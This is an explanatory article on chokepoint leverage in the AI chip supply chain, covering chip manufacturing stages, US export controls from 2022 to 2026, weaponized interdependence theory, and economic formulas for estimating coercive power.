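# Chokepoint leverage in the AI chip supply chain

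## How an AI chip is made and who makes its parts

Chokepoint leverage is the power a state has over a rival when it can cut off something the rival needs and cannot soon replace. Sea straits and payment networks are older examples, and the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models are a recent one. These chips pass through a long chain of factories, and at several points only a few companies can do the most advanced work, nearly all in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration to restrict China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the purpose is to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for building and running frontier AI models, military and civilian.

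A supply stage is one step in making an AI chip, with its own firms, equipment and know-how. A chokepoint is a stage from which one state or coalition can exclude others who have no ready alternative. A state's leverage is the loss it can credibly impose by restricting supply, weighed against its own loss from doing so. Most of the debate about AI chips concerns four stages: lithography tools, leading-edge fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

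### From design to server

An AI chip is actually a module containing several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's B300 is a convenient example. It is not Nvidia's newest design, but the GB series it belongs to was still shipping in August 2026 as the company's next platform, Vera Rubin, entered deployment (Lee, 2026, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*). A B300 contains two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of memory, which hold the data. (A die is a single rectangle of silicon cut from a round wafer.) Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip with specialised software but owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

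TSMC needs tools to make chips, and the best known are lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern. They use light to project an image of one layer of the circuit onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or deposit material where the light fell, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 or 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A chip like the B300 needs EUV for its finest layers and DUV for many of the rest. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines. It also leads in DUV, where its rivals are Nikon and Canon of Japan. The etching, deposition and inspection tools come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The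 Netherlands and Japan both make key chipmaking components for the Chinese market, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), then fabricates the logic dies. Leading-edge fabrication uses the most advanced production processes available. The industry names these processes in nanometres, although the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, uses a TSMC process called 4NP. Two competing AI chips, Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350, use 3-nanometre processes.

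TSMC's market share depends a good deal on how the market is defined. The relevant figure for AI chips is its share of the 3- to 5-nanometre processes used to make the AI chips of 2025, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at about 90% of world fabrication. Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 75% of revenue from all foundry work, including old processes for cheap chips, in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6% and SMIC of China at 5%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% for the year of a much wider market that also includes companies manufacturing their own non-memory chips. TSMC has competitors on the newest processes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel brought a 2-nanometre PC processor to market in the first quarter of 2026 and Samsung a 2-nanometre phone processor.

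While TSMC works on the logic, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The company starts with DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It thins the DRAM dies, runs vertical wires through them and stacks them. The stack can pass data to the processor much faster than separate memory chips on a circuit board could. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the older H200. By the end of 2025, HBM had grown to about two-thirds of component costs for the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

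Three companies share the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron, an American company, 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, and Counterpoint expects Samsung to take first place in 2027 because of its next-generation product, HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same three companies lead the DRAM market as a whole, where the Chinese maker CXMT holds 9%.

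Packaging joins an AI chip's logic and memory. It used to mean little more than putting a die in a protective case with metal contacts, but conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Advanced packaging joins several dies into one module with very dense connections. The best-known process, TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, and mounts the whole on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals in and out.

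The only supplier Epoch AI names for this step is TSMC, which does most of its CoWoS work in Taiwan. In *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, Saleem (2026) reported in July 2026 that TSMC had begun making dies at its Arizona plant for the GB300, which pairs B300s with a central processor. The dies still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Based on trade estimates, Epoch AI puts it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 13,000 to 16,000 two years earlier. Zeng gives the company's target as 125,000 a month.

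After testing, the module goes onto a circuit board and into a server. Foxconn of Taiwan is among the largest assemblers. The server has its own supply chain for central processors, network links, power supplies, cooling and a great deal of ordinary memory. 凤凰网 reports that each central processor in a Vera Rubin rack comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM. Nvidia has also been paying to secure capacity beyond chip fabrication. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, for capacity that should arrive in 2027 and 2028. In November 2026 Nvidia announced further commitments with partners including Foxconn, the American packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply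 Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*).

### Equipment, components and services

The four stages do not all sell the same kind of thing, and a cut-off works differently for each kind.

A lithography machine is equipment that a factory buys once and uses for years. If the seller stops delivering, the factory cannot expand, but its existing machines keep printing wafers as long as the owner can find spare parts and people to repair them.

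HBM is a component, and each B300 uses eight stacks of it. A company that loses its HBM supplier can keep making modules until its stock runs out, so it has good reason to stockpile HBM if it expects to be cut off.

Fabrication and packaging are services. TSMC sells time in its factories, on a process it developed, to customers whose engineers have designed their chips for that process. The B300 dies it makes are components of the module, but they are Nvidia's and of no use to AMD. If a foundry turns a customer away, the customer still has its design but must rework it for another foundry's process before that foundry can manufacture it.

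These categories overlap somewhat. Toolmakers sell maintenance, a service, along with their machines. Buyers short of components may also end up paying for equipment. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix and to pay for the ASML machines used in them.

### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain things abroad, or to certain recipients, without the government's permission, called a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, according to the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*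 (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also cover goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or equipment.

BIS can require an export licence based on the product, the company receiving it or its use. BIS gives controlled products a classification code, and the exporter looks up which destinations need a licence for that code. Advanced computing chips come under 3A090, with a sub-entry, 3A090.c, for HBM. BIS also keeps lists of foreign firms that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, the best known being the Entity List. A supplier may need a licence to sell a listed firm something that it could sell without one to an unlisted firm in the same country. As an example of a rule based on use, since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for AI chips that they know will go into a data centre selling large amounts of computing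 power to Chinese companies.

An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to sell, depending on how BIS treats the application. Under a "presumption of denial" the exporter should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each sale individually. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing the list of controlled products.

### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

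Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend as expansion "albeit in fits and starts". The main steps show this uneven expansion, though one, over Nvidia's H200, clearly went the other way.

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences to send China certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer items, and restricts Americans from helping some Chinese chip factories, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) sets out.
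- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens these rules and extends them to more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM to the products that need a licence for China.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also covers the weights (learned parameters) of some advanced models.
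- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule, by the dates in Pillsbury, another law firm's account.
- 29 August 2025: BIS removes Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix from a programme that had spared approved plants in China from seeking a licence for each shipment, a step Global Trade Alert lists.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, and on 10 November suspends it for a year.
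- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports.
- 15 January 2026: BIS carries this out by moving certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that a buyer with a Chinese parent company needs a licensed supplier wherever the buyer is located, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023.
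- 9 November 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: BIS brings in the data-centre rule on remote access, requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers), and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster explains.

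## What weaponized interdependence theory claims

US chip controls reach foreign companies such as TSMC and ASML, giving Washington a say in what both may sell to China. The best-known explanation for this kind of power is weaponized interdependence, a theory that political scientists Farrell and Newman set out in a 2019 article of that name. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on export controls, summarizes how advocates apply the theory to chips. They argue that because China depends on imported semiconductor technology, the influence of the United States and its allies over the supply chain gives them a potent weapon. The article then considers whether the weapon is as potent as advocates claim.

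Farrell and Newman were answering an older view, which Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye did most to develop. In that view, trade makes states depend on one another, so a state that attacks its partners economically also hurts itself. Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked like the hub of many networks but expected other hubs to appear and the imbalance to shrink, whereas Farrell and Newman think it tends to grow.

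### The four premises

The theory starts from the claim that economic networks become unequal. A network consists of nodes (banks, say, or computers) and the ties between them, and a node's degree is the number of ties it has. In many real networks, a few nodes, or hubs, have a very high degree and most have a low one. Farrell and Newman give several reasons why hubs appear without anyone planning them. New members are slightly more likely to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so early leads grow. Some services also become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. Well-connected members also get more information and learn faster, and others connect to them to learn from them.

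Next, hubs become hard to avoid. Someone who leaves Facebook for a better service gains little unless their friends leave too, and a bank that wants to leave a payment system faces the same problem. Farrell and Newman limit this claim to the short and medium term and accept that networks can change later.

The third premise is that most hubs are in the advanced industrial economies, above all the United States, because American and other Western firms led innovation when the latest wave of globalisation began.

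States enter the theory only at its last step. A state can use a hub if it has legal or physical authority over it and domestic institutions (agencies, laws and powers to compel companies) suited to the job. It can then gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also deny others use of the hub or penalise them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together.

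Weaponized interdependence has precedents. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications that international trade relied on, and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to escape British control of submarine telegraph cables by developing wireless.

### Market size and two-country dependence

Scholars already knew two other ways to turn trade into pressure. One is for a country with a large market to threaten to close it. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13% of world imports (Fishman 2026, *How to Fight an Economic War*), so a country shut out of the US market could still sell to nearly 90% of the world economy. In 2025, US tariffs sharply cut Brazil's and China's exports to the United States, but both countries set records for total exports.

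The other way is two-country dependence, where one state relies on a good from another and has no substitute supplier. In a 2022 interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT, Farrell said some apparent examples fall outside his theory because the target had alternatives. If Australia refused to sell coal to China, for example, Chinese companies would pay more and buy it elsewhere. But a global bank that loses access to dollar clearing, the system that settles payments in dollars, can no longer do business with most of the world's other banks, including many with no particular tie to the United States.

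Chips fit somewhat awkwardly into this scheme. In 2018 the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American components. Farrell and Newman think the episode pushed China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers, but they accept that some of the dependence it exposed was the ordinary kind between two countries.

### SWIFT and the internet

Farrell and Newman's first case is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year.

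In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records of those messages, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data by subpoena. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist funding. When the programme became public, some European politicians objected, but the dominant coalition in the EU quietly approved as long as Washington shared what it found.

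In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU banned financial messaging services to listed Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could have managed this alone, because the EU lacked the institutions and the United States would have struggled against concerted European opposition. In 2018, however, American threats seem to have been enough despite EU resistance. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again, and SWIFT dropped key Iranian banks, saying it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

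The second case is the internet, which is easier to control than many people in the 1990s thought. They believed nobody could control it because data could always be rerouted, but about 300 cables carry 97% of traffic between continents, and a few American companies handle much of the world's online activity. The US government exploited this concentration extensively for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, and it also copied data in bulk from the networks of companies such as AT&T.

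The United States made almost no attempt to cut other countries off from the internet. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to domestic institutions: the United States had committed to letting online businesses regulate themselves, and it had no internet counterpart to the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions. They also say that successive administrations believed an open internet served American interests. These two explanations are hard to separate, since a government that sees no use for a power has little reason to build the institutions for it. Farrell and Newman offer their two cases, financial messaging and the internet, only as a check on whether the theory is plausible. Both cases also concern services that carry messages between users, while chips are physical goods.

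### The limits of the theory

Farrell and Newman do not think that all trade works this way. Markets for oil and other commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure have no single point of control. Some industries never became international. States that trade little have less to lose from a cut-off, and those that expect one may try to leave the network.

Farrell told Japan SPOTLIGHT that supply chains were a less obvious target than finance. He said they had become so complex that they might contain unnoticed chokepoints, but he did not expect to find other sectors as centralised as finance.

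Other writers are more willing to treat the two alike. Drezner, another political scientist, lists the supply chains for top-end semiconductors alongside SWIFT and undersea cables as networks that become costlier to replace once they have attracted enough users. The main objection to applying the theory to chips is that chip production doesn't really work this way. When a bank in Peru joins SWIFT, a bank in Nigeria benefits because the two can now exchange payment instructions. TSMC's EUV machines do not print any better when Samsung buys some too. If anything, the two companies compete for ASML's limited output. ASML is protected mainly because its machines are extraordinarily hard to copy.

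Fuller (2024), in *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, makes a version of this objection, arguing that the theory works well for information networks but less well for physical goods. For goods, Fuller argues, a chokepoint is better understood as leverage over an input essential to a task. Fuller judges how long a chokepoint will last by the relationships between firms along the chain. If a supplier works closely with its customers, a newcomer without such relationships will find it very hard to displace the supplier. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (2022) applies the same approach to chip-design software and chipmaking equipment in the US campaign against the Chinese technology company Huawei. It also considers the companies' commercial interests, which the controls can change. Fuller admits that the approach predicts well only in certain industries.

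*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) distinguishes several reasons why a state might treat a good as strategic. One is dependency, where the good has few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary could cut off the supply. The paper's example is nitrates for explosives, which Germany could no longer import from Chile after the British naval blockade in the First World War. Another reason is cumulative advantage, where economies of scale and steep learning curves keep newcomers out. The example is aircraft engines, in which Chinese firms still lagged despite government support. The paper puts integrated circuits under dependency, but advanced chips seem to belong under both, because concentrated supply makes a cut-off damaging and the learning curve prolongs the damage by slowing new suppliers.

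The distinction affects what a target has to do to escape. To replace SWIFT, China would need to persuade thousands of foreign banks to switch. Fishman reports that China's own payment system has about 1,700 participating institutions, and he sees it more as insurance for a crisis than as a global rival to the dollar system. China could replace ASML without any foreign users if it built a machine that works in Chinese factories. That is an extremely difficult engineering problem, but a single determined state can work on it alone.

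However, network effects are only one of the mechanisms in Farrell and Newman's first premise, and others do apply to chips. Large orders help pay for the next production process, and a foundry gets better at making chips as it makes more of them. The theory therefore still partly explains how hubs form, but it needs a different explanation of why users cannot leave.

In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas (2024) warns of "mirage" chokepoints, which look strong because American firms have a high market share. Dallas argues that market share is a good guide to a chokepoint's strength only if the supply chain is linear and the target needs the final product to achieve its aims. Otherwise, the target may redesign the product or achieve the same aims another way. *The Illusion of Controls* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) goes further and cites semiconductors as evidence that countries cannot easily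 weaponize supply chains.

### Beaumier and Cartwright's map of the chip industry

Most writing on the theory talks about networks without measuring any. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, did measure them. They wanted to explain how the United States could restrict the world's chip supply when it accounted for only 13% of trade in finished chips in 2019. They divided the industry into four linked networks, with countries as the nodes, and calculated each country's "strength centrality" in each:

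$$S_i = \sum_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the size of the tie between country $i$ and country $j$, and $S_i$ is the sum of country $i$'s ties to all its partners. In a trade network, $S_i$ is the total value of the country's exports or imports, depending on which direction is counted. High exports suggest that other countries may depend on it, and high imports suggest that it may depend on others.

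The design network was measured by counting how often patents from one country cited patents from another, because trade statistics do not capture design. Only inventions with patent filings in Europe, the United States and Japan were included, to screen out low-quality ones.

| Network | Data | Most central countries | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Patent citations, 1956–2019 | United States, cited almost three times as often as Japan | Marginal |
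| Materials | Trade in silicon and hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | China, as the largest exporter of both | Also the largest importer of silicon, since it relies on others to purify it |
| Production equipment | Trade in chipmaking equipment, 2019 | Japan, United States and Netherlands, as exporters | Buys 52% of its imports from those three |
| Finished chips | Trade in semiconductors, 2019 | Taiwan and South Korea, as exporters | Third-largest exporter and by far the largest importer |

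The United States clearly leads in chip design. Besides the patents, US companies had more than 95% of the market for chip-design software. Beaumier and Cartwright's figures also put the country among the three leading exporters of equipment, so their conclusion that no country is central in more than one network is slightly too simple.

They then compared two attempts to use a chokepoint. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan made it harder for its companies to sell South Korea three chemicals that chipmakers need. Japan reportedly made about 70% of the world's chip-grade hydrogen fluoride and 90% of the other two. Despite this dominance, the attempt failed. South Korea imported more hydrogen fluoride from China and built up its own purification plants with help from Japanese firms. It also found a Belgian source for one of the other chemicals. By 2021 its semiconductor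 exports were almost back to their 2018 peak.

The other case is Huawei. In 2019 the United States put the company on the Entity List, which stopped it from buying American chips, but Huawei kept buying from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American software or technology. A foundry that kept supplying Huawei risked losing access to American software and equipment. The extended rule worked much better than the Entity List alone. Huawei's chairman put the cost to the company at about $30 billion a year, and Huawei fell from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five.

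In what Beaumier and Cartwright call cross-network weaponization, a state uses a hub it controls in one network to command a hub it does not control in another. This requires a network structure that links the two hubs and laws that reach foreign companies.

The comparison is good evidence that market share alone is a poor guide to leverage, since Japan had a very large share and lost. It is weaker evidence that design gave the United States its power over Huawei, because the 2020 rule also threatened foundries with the loss of American equipment. The data are also coarse, because the trade category for finished chips includes both cheap components and the most advanced processors, and none of the four networks isolates high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The map shows where countries stood in the whole industry in 2019, and AI chips are a small and unusual part of that industry.

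### What makes a true chokepoint

Farrell and Newman explain which states can use a hub, but for a physical product one also needs to know which stages of production can serve as control points. A stage can serve as one if it meets four conditions. It must have few suppliers. The controlling state must be able to order all of them not to sell, either directly or through allies that agree to use their own powers (allied jurisdiction). The target must have no substitute within the period that matters. And the controlling state must be able to tell who has the item and whether its order is being obeyed (observability).

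Other authors list different criteria. Fishman, who writes about economic warfare in general, gives three for a true chokepoint: one country or a coalition of close allies has a dominant share of the market (close to 90%), substitutes are unavailable in the short term, and the controlling side can inflict much more harm than it suffers. Wilse-Samson, in the online textbook *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, lists four criteria that focus on the product and its market.

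| Condition | Fishman | Farrell and Newman | Ding and Dafoe (dependency) | Wilse-Samson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Near monopoly | One or a few hubs | Concentrated supply | Geographic or corporate concentration |
| Jurisdiction | One country or close allies hold the share | Authority over the hub, with suitable institutions | An adversary could plausibly intervene | Not listed |
| No substitutes | None in the short term | Hub very hard to bypass | Few substitutes | Technically hard to replace, and years to build alternatives |
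| Observability | Not listed | A separate power, the panopticon effect | Not listed | Not listed |
| Harm | Much greater for the target | Not a separate condition | The good must be essential | Critical to downstream industries |

People who agree about concentration and substitutes can still disagree about whether a particular product is a chokepoint, usually because they have different periods in mind. In 2022, Farrell called rare earths an intermediate case. China dominated processing mostly because the work was dirty and dangerous, so he expected other countries to quickly find ways to do it if China pushed its threat too far. Fishman treats rare earths as a clear chokepoint. A typical mining project takes nine years to start producing, and even the US Treasury secretary's optimistic estimate for breaking China's hold was two years. When China restricted exports in April 2025, Ford had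 to close a car factory temporarily within weeks. Fishman's classification is more useful for understanding a crisis that lasts months.

A large market share doesn't always give a country lasting power. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shortages followed when China kept its output at home. But American factories quadrupled their production of N95 masks within a year, so China gained very little lasting power from its share.

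Fishman's third mark, asymmetric harm, is a real addition. It affects how much leverage a chokepoint gives, though not whether the state can carry out a cut-off. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere, but heavy US tariffs on Canada would also raise American petrol and electricity prices and disrupt car production. The United States therefore exempted most Canadian goods. The harm from a rare-earth cut-off would be far more lopsided. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of one of them, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

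In finance, control of a hub tends to bring information with it. SWIFT, for example, handles every message itself, so it can see what a bank is doing and refuse to serve it. A chip supplier loses sight of a chip once it leaves the warehouse, and the buyer may resell it, so the state controlling the supply chain has to get that information some other way.

### Denial, coercion and information

A state may want several things from a chokepoint, and these aims can conflict. A state using denial restricts supply to weaken the target. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave this as the purpose of the chip controls when he said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". A state using coercion threatens a restriction, or offers to lift one, to change what the target does. The SWIFT ban on Iran became coercive once its removal was part of a negotiation.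 A state may also want information, as the US Treasury did when it searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funding.

Denial sacrifices information, because a bank expelled from SWIFT no longer sends messages for anyone to read. For chips, the conflict between denial and coercion is more important, and Fishman explains it using a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States wants to deter an invasion by threatening to cut off technology, it should let China become more dependent now and hold the threat in reserve. If it wants to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut China off now. An essay in War on the Rocks, written after the summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026, takes the first approach and argues that China's dependence on Western-led supply chains is the most reliable deterrent.

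American officials have often disagreed about which of these they were doing. Farrell told Japan SPOTLIGHT that during the campaign against Huawei, some members of the first Trump administration wanted to destroy the company, while Trump probably saw it as a bargaining chip for a trade deal. Fishman describes a similar split in the second administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio belongs to a camp that wants tighter controls to slow China's progress in AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

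The December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 is closer to Lutnick's position. It immediately gives up some denial, but it adds to American coercive power only if Chinese companies come to rely on the chips and the Chinese government believes that Washington would stop the sales and accept the consequences.

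## Few suppliers and no substitutes: how much a cut-off hurts

Two of the four conditions for a control point, few suppliers and no substitutes, determine how much a cut-off would hurt the target. The other two, jurisdiction and observability, determine whether a state can carry one out. Here, a stage has few suppliers when companies inside the controlling coalition make nearly all of the product. A substitute can be another supplier, another product or a new design, as long as it does the same job in time.

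A stage of the supply chain gives leverage only if it has few suppliers and no ready substitutes. Fishman gives clothing and furniture as examples of goods that would make poor weapons even for a monopolist, because other countries could quickly and cheaply start making them. Most economies can hardly do without oil in the short term, but it has too many sellers for any one of them to cut off a buyer.

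### How much the other suppliers must grow

Suppose a country buys 100 units of some chip material a month, 80 of them from a coalition that then stops selling. The remaining suppliers used to sell it 20 units and now have to sell it 100, which means growing by 400%. In general, if the coalition supplied a share $s$, the remaining suppliers must grow by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

At a share of 90%, the remaining suppliers must grow by 900%, and at 95% by 1,900%. The required growth more than doubles between 80% and 90%, and again between 90% and 95%.

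This calculation assumes that the outside suppliers can serve the target only by making more, but often they can also drop other customers. The coalition still sells to everyone except the target, so the outsiders' existing customers can switch to the coalition and free up supply. If the coalition makes 80% of the world's output and the target uses 15%, the outsiders' 20% could cover the target without any growth, provided enough of their customers switched. With the coalition at 90%, the outsiders would have to grow by half even if all their customers switched, and at 95% they would have to triple their output.

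Cutting off a small buyer therefore requires control of a larger share of the world market than cutting off a big buyer like China. Swapping customers also works only for fairly standard products. It is easy with crude oil but very hard with a chip designed for one foundry's process.

### How easily buyers can switch

The replacement arithmetic treats every unit as equally good, but one supplier's product may suit a buyer much better than another's. Economists measure how readily buyers substitute one product for another with the elasticity of substitution, $e$. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, purchases from it fall by about $e$% relative to purchases from the other. A high $e$ means the products are nearly interchangeable.

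A common simplification is to treat $e$ as constant, whatever the suppliers' shares. The effective price of the input, meaning the cost of getting a given amount of use out of the best available mix of suppliers, is then

$$P=\Big(\sum_i a_i\,p_i^{\,1-e}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-e}}$$

where $p_i$ is supplier $i$'s price and $a_i$ reflects how well its version suits the buyer. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. Taking away suppliers with a combined share $s$ leaves $1-s$ of the sum, so for any $e$ above 1 the price changes by a factor of

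$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}=(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{e-1}}$$

| Share lost | Growth required of the rest | Price multiple at e = 6 | At e = 3 | At e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 80% | 400% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 85% | 567% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 44 |
| 90% | 900% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 95% | 1,900% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 400 |

A multiple as high as 400 means that the buyer would go without, since nobody would pay 400 times the old price. As $e$ falls towards 1, the multiple grows without limit, because the buyer then needs at least something from every supplier.

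The table also shows why neither condition is enough alone. At an elasticity of 6, losing 95% of supply almost doubles the effective price, an increase most buyers could survive. At an elasticity of 1.5, losing a supplier with only 10% of the market raises the effective price by about 23%.

### Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's measure of power

A large price multiple may do little damage if the target hardly spends anything on the input. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the same elasticity formula into an estimate of what a whole economy would lose. Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, a set of lecture slides, gives a one-line version:

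$$\text{Power}\;\propto\; w\times\frac{1}{e-1}\times\big[-\log(1-s)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the share of the target's spending on the input, and the rest is the logarithm of the price multiple. For an input that accounts for 1% of spending, losing 95% of supply raises overall costs by about 1.5% when $e$ is 3 and by about 6% when $e$ is 1.5. These figures assume that producers can partly replace the missing input with other things.

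The full measure also accounts for domestic suppliers. It compares the profits of companies in the target country with and without the inputs that the threatening state (the "hegemon") controls. The difference is the most that the hegemon can demand, because a company would do better to accept the cut-off than to meet a higher demand. The result is a percentage of profits, so the same loss is a smaller percentage of national income.

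For simplicity, Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is too small for its purchases to move world prices and that its companies have had time to choose all their inputs afresh, so the estimates are for the medium run. They also assume an elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers of 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance, and half as much between foreign and domestic suppliers. They apply the measure to 2019 data, first for the United States and China alone and then for coalitions. The American coalition includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so it covers every country with a leading role in AI chips. The Chinese coalition includes Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

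They find that finance is an important source of power for America and even more so for the coalition, which often controls over 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that a country buys. Almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. With their elasticity for finance, controlling 80% of foreign supply implies a price multiple of 8, and controlling 90% implies a multiple of 19. For goods, the multiple only rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

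In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, a magazine article for the International Monetary Fund, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write that a target has almost no viable alternatives when the hegemon's market share is 95%. At 85%, they write, the target has meaningful options and the hegemon's leverage "dissipates rapidly". This is somewhat stronger than the one-line formula supports. In that formula, going from 95% to 85% reduces the hegemon's power by 37% at any elasticity, which is a large loss but leaves the hegemon with most of its power.

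The estimates are too broad to show much about AI chips in particular. In their main results, the three economists group everything outside finance into one sector. They acknowledge that this can hide narrow inputs that one side controls, and they mention rare earths as a possible example.

Spending shares can also understate the harm from a cut-off when a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. An AI chip designed for eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory doesn't work as intended with four stacks and a bigger processor. Losing an input that makes up a small part of a country's spending can therefore stop production of something far more valuable.

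### Capacity, stockpiles and time

The price formula assumes that surviving suppliers will sell any quantity at the old price, which chip factories can't do. If the survivors are already running at full capacity, the target can get more only by outbidding other customers, and how much the survivors can make matters more than how well the products substitute for one another. China is also too large a buyer of chips for the small-economy assumption to hold. Clayton and colleagues list "time to build" among possible additions to later versions of their measure.

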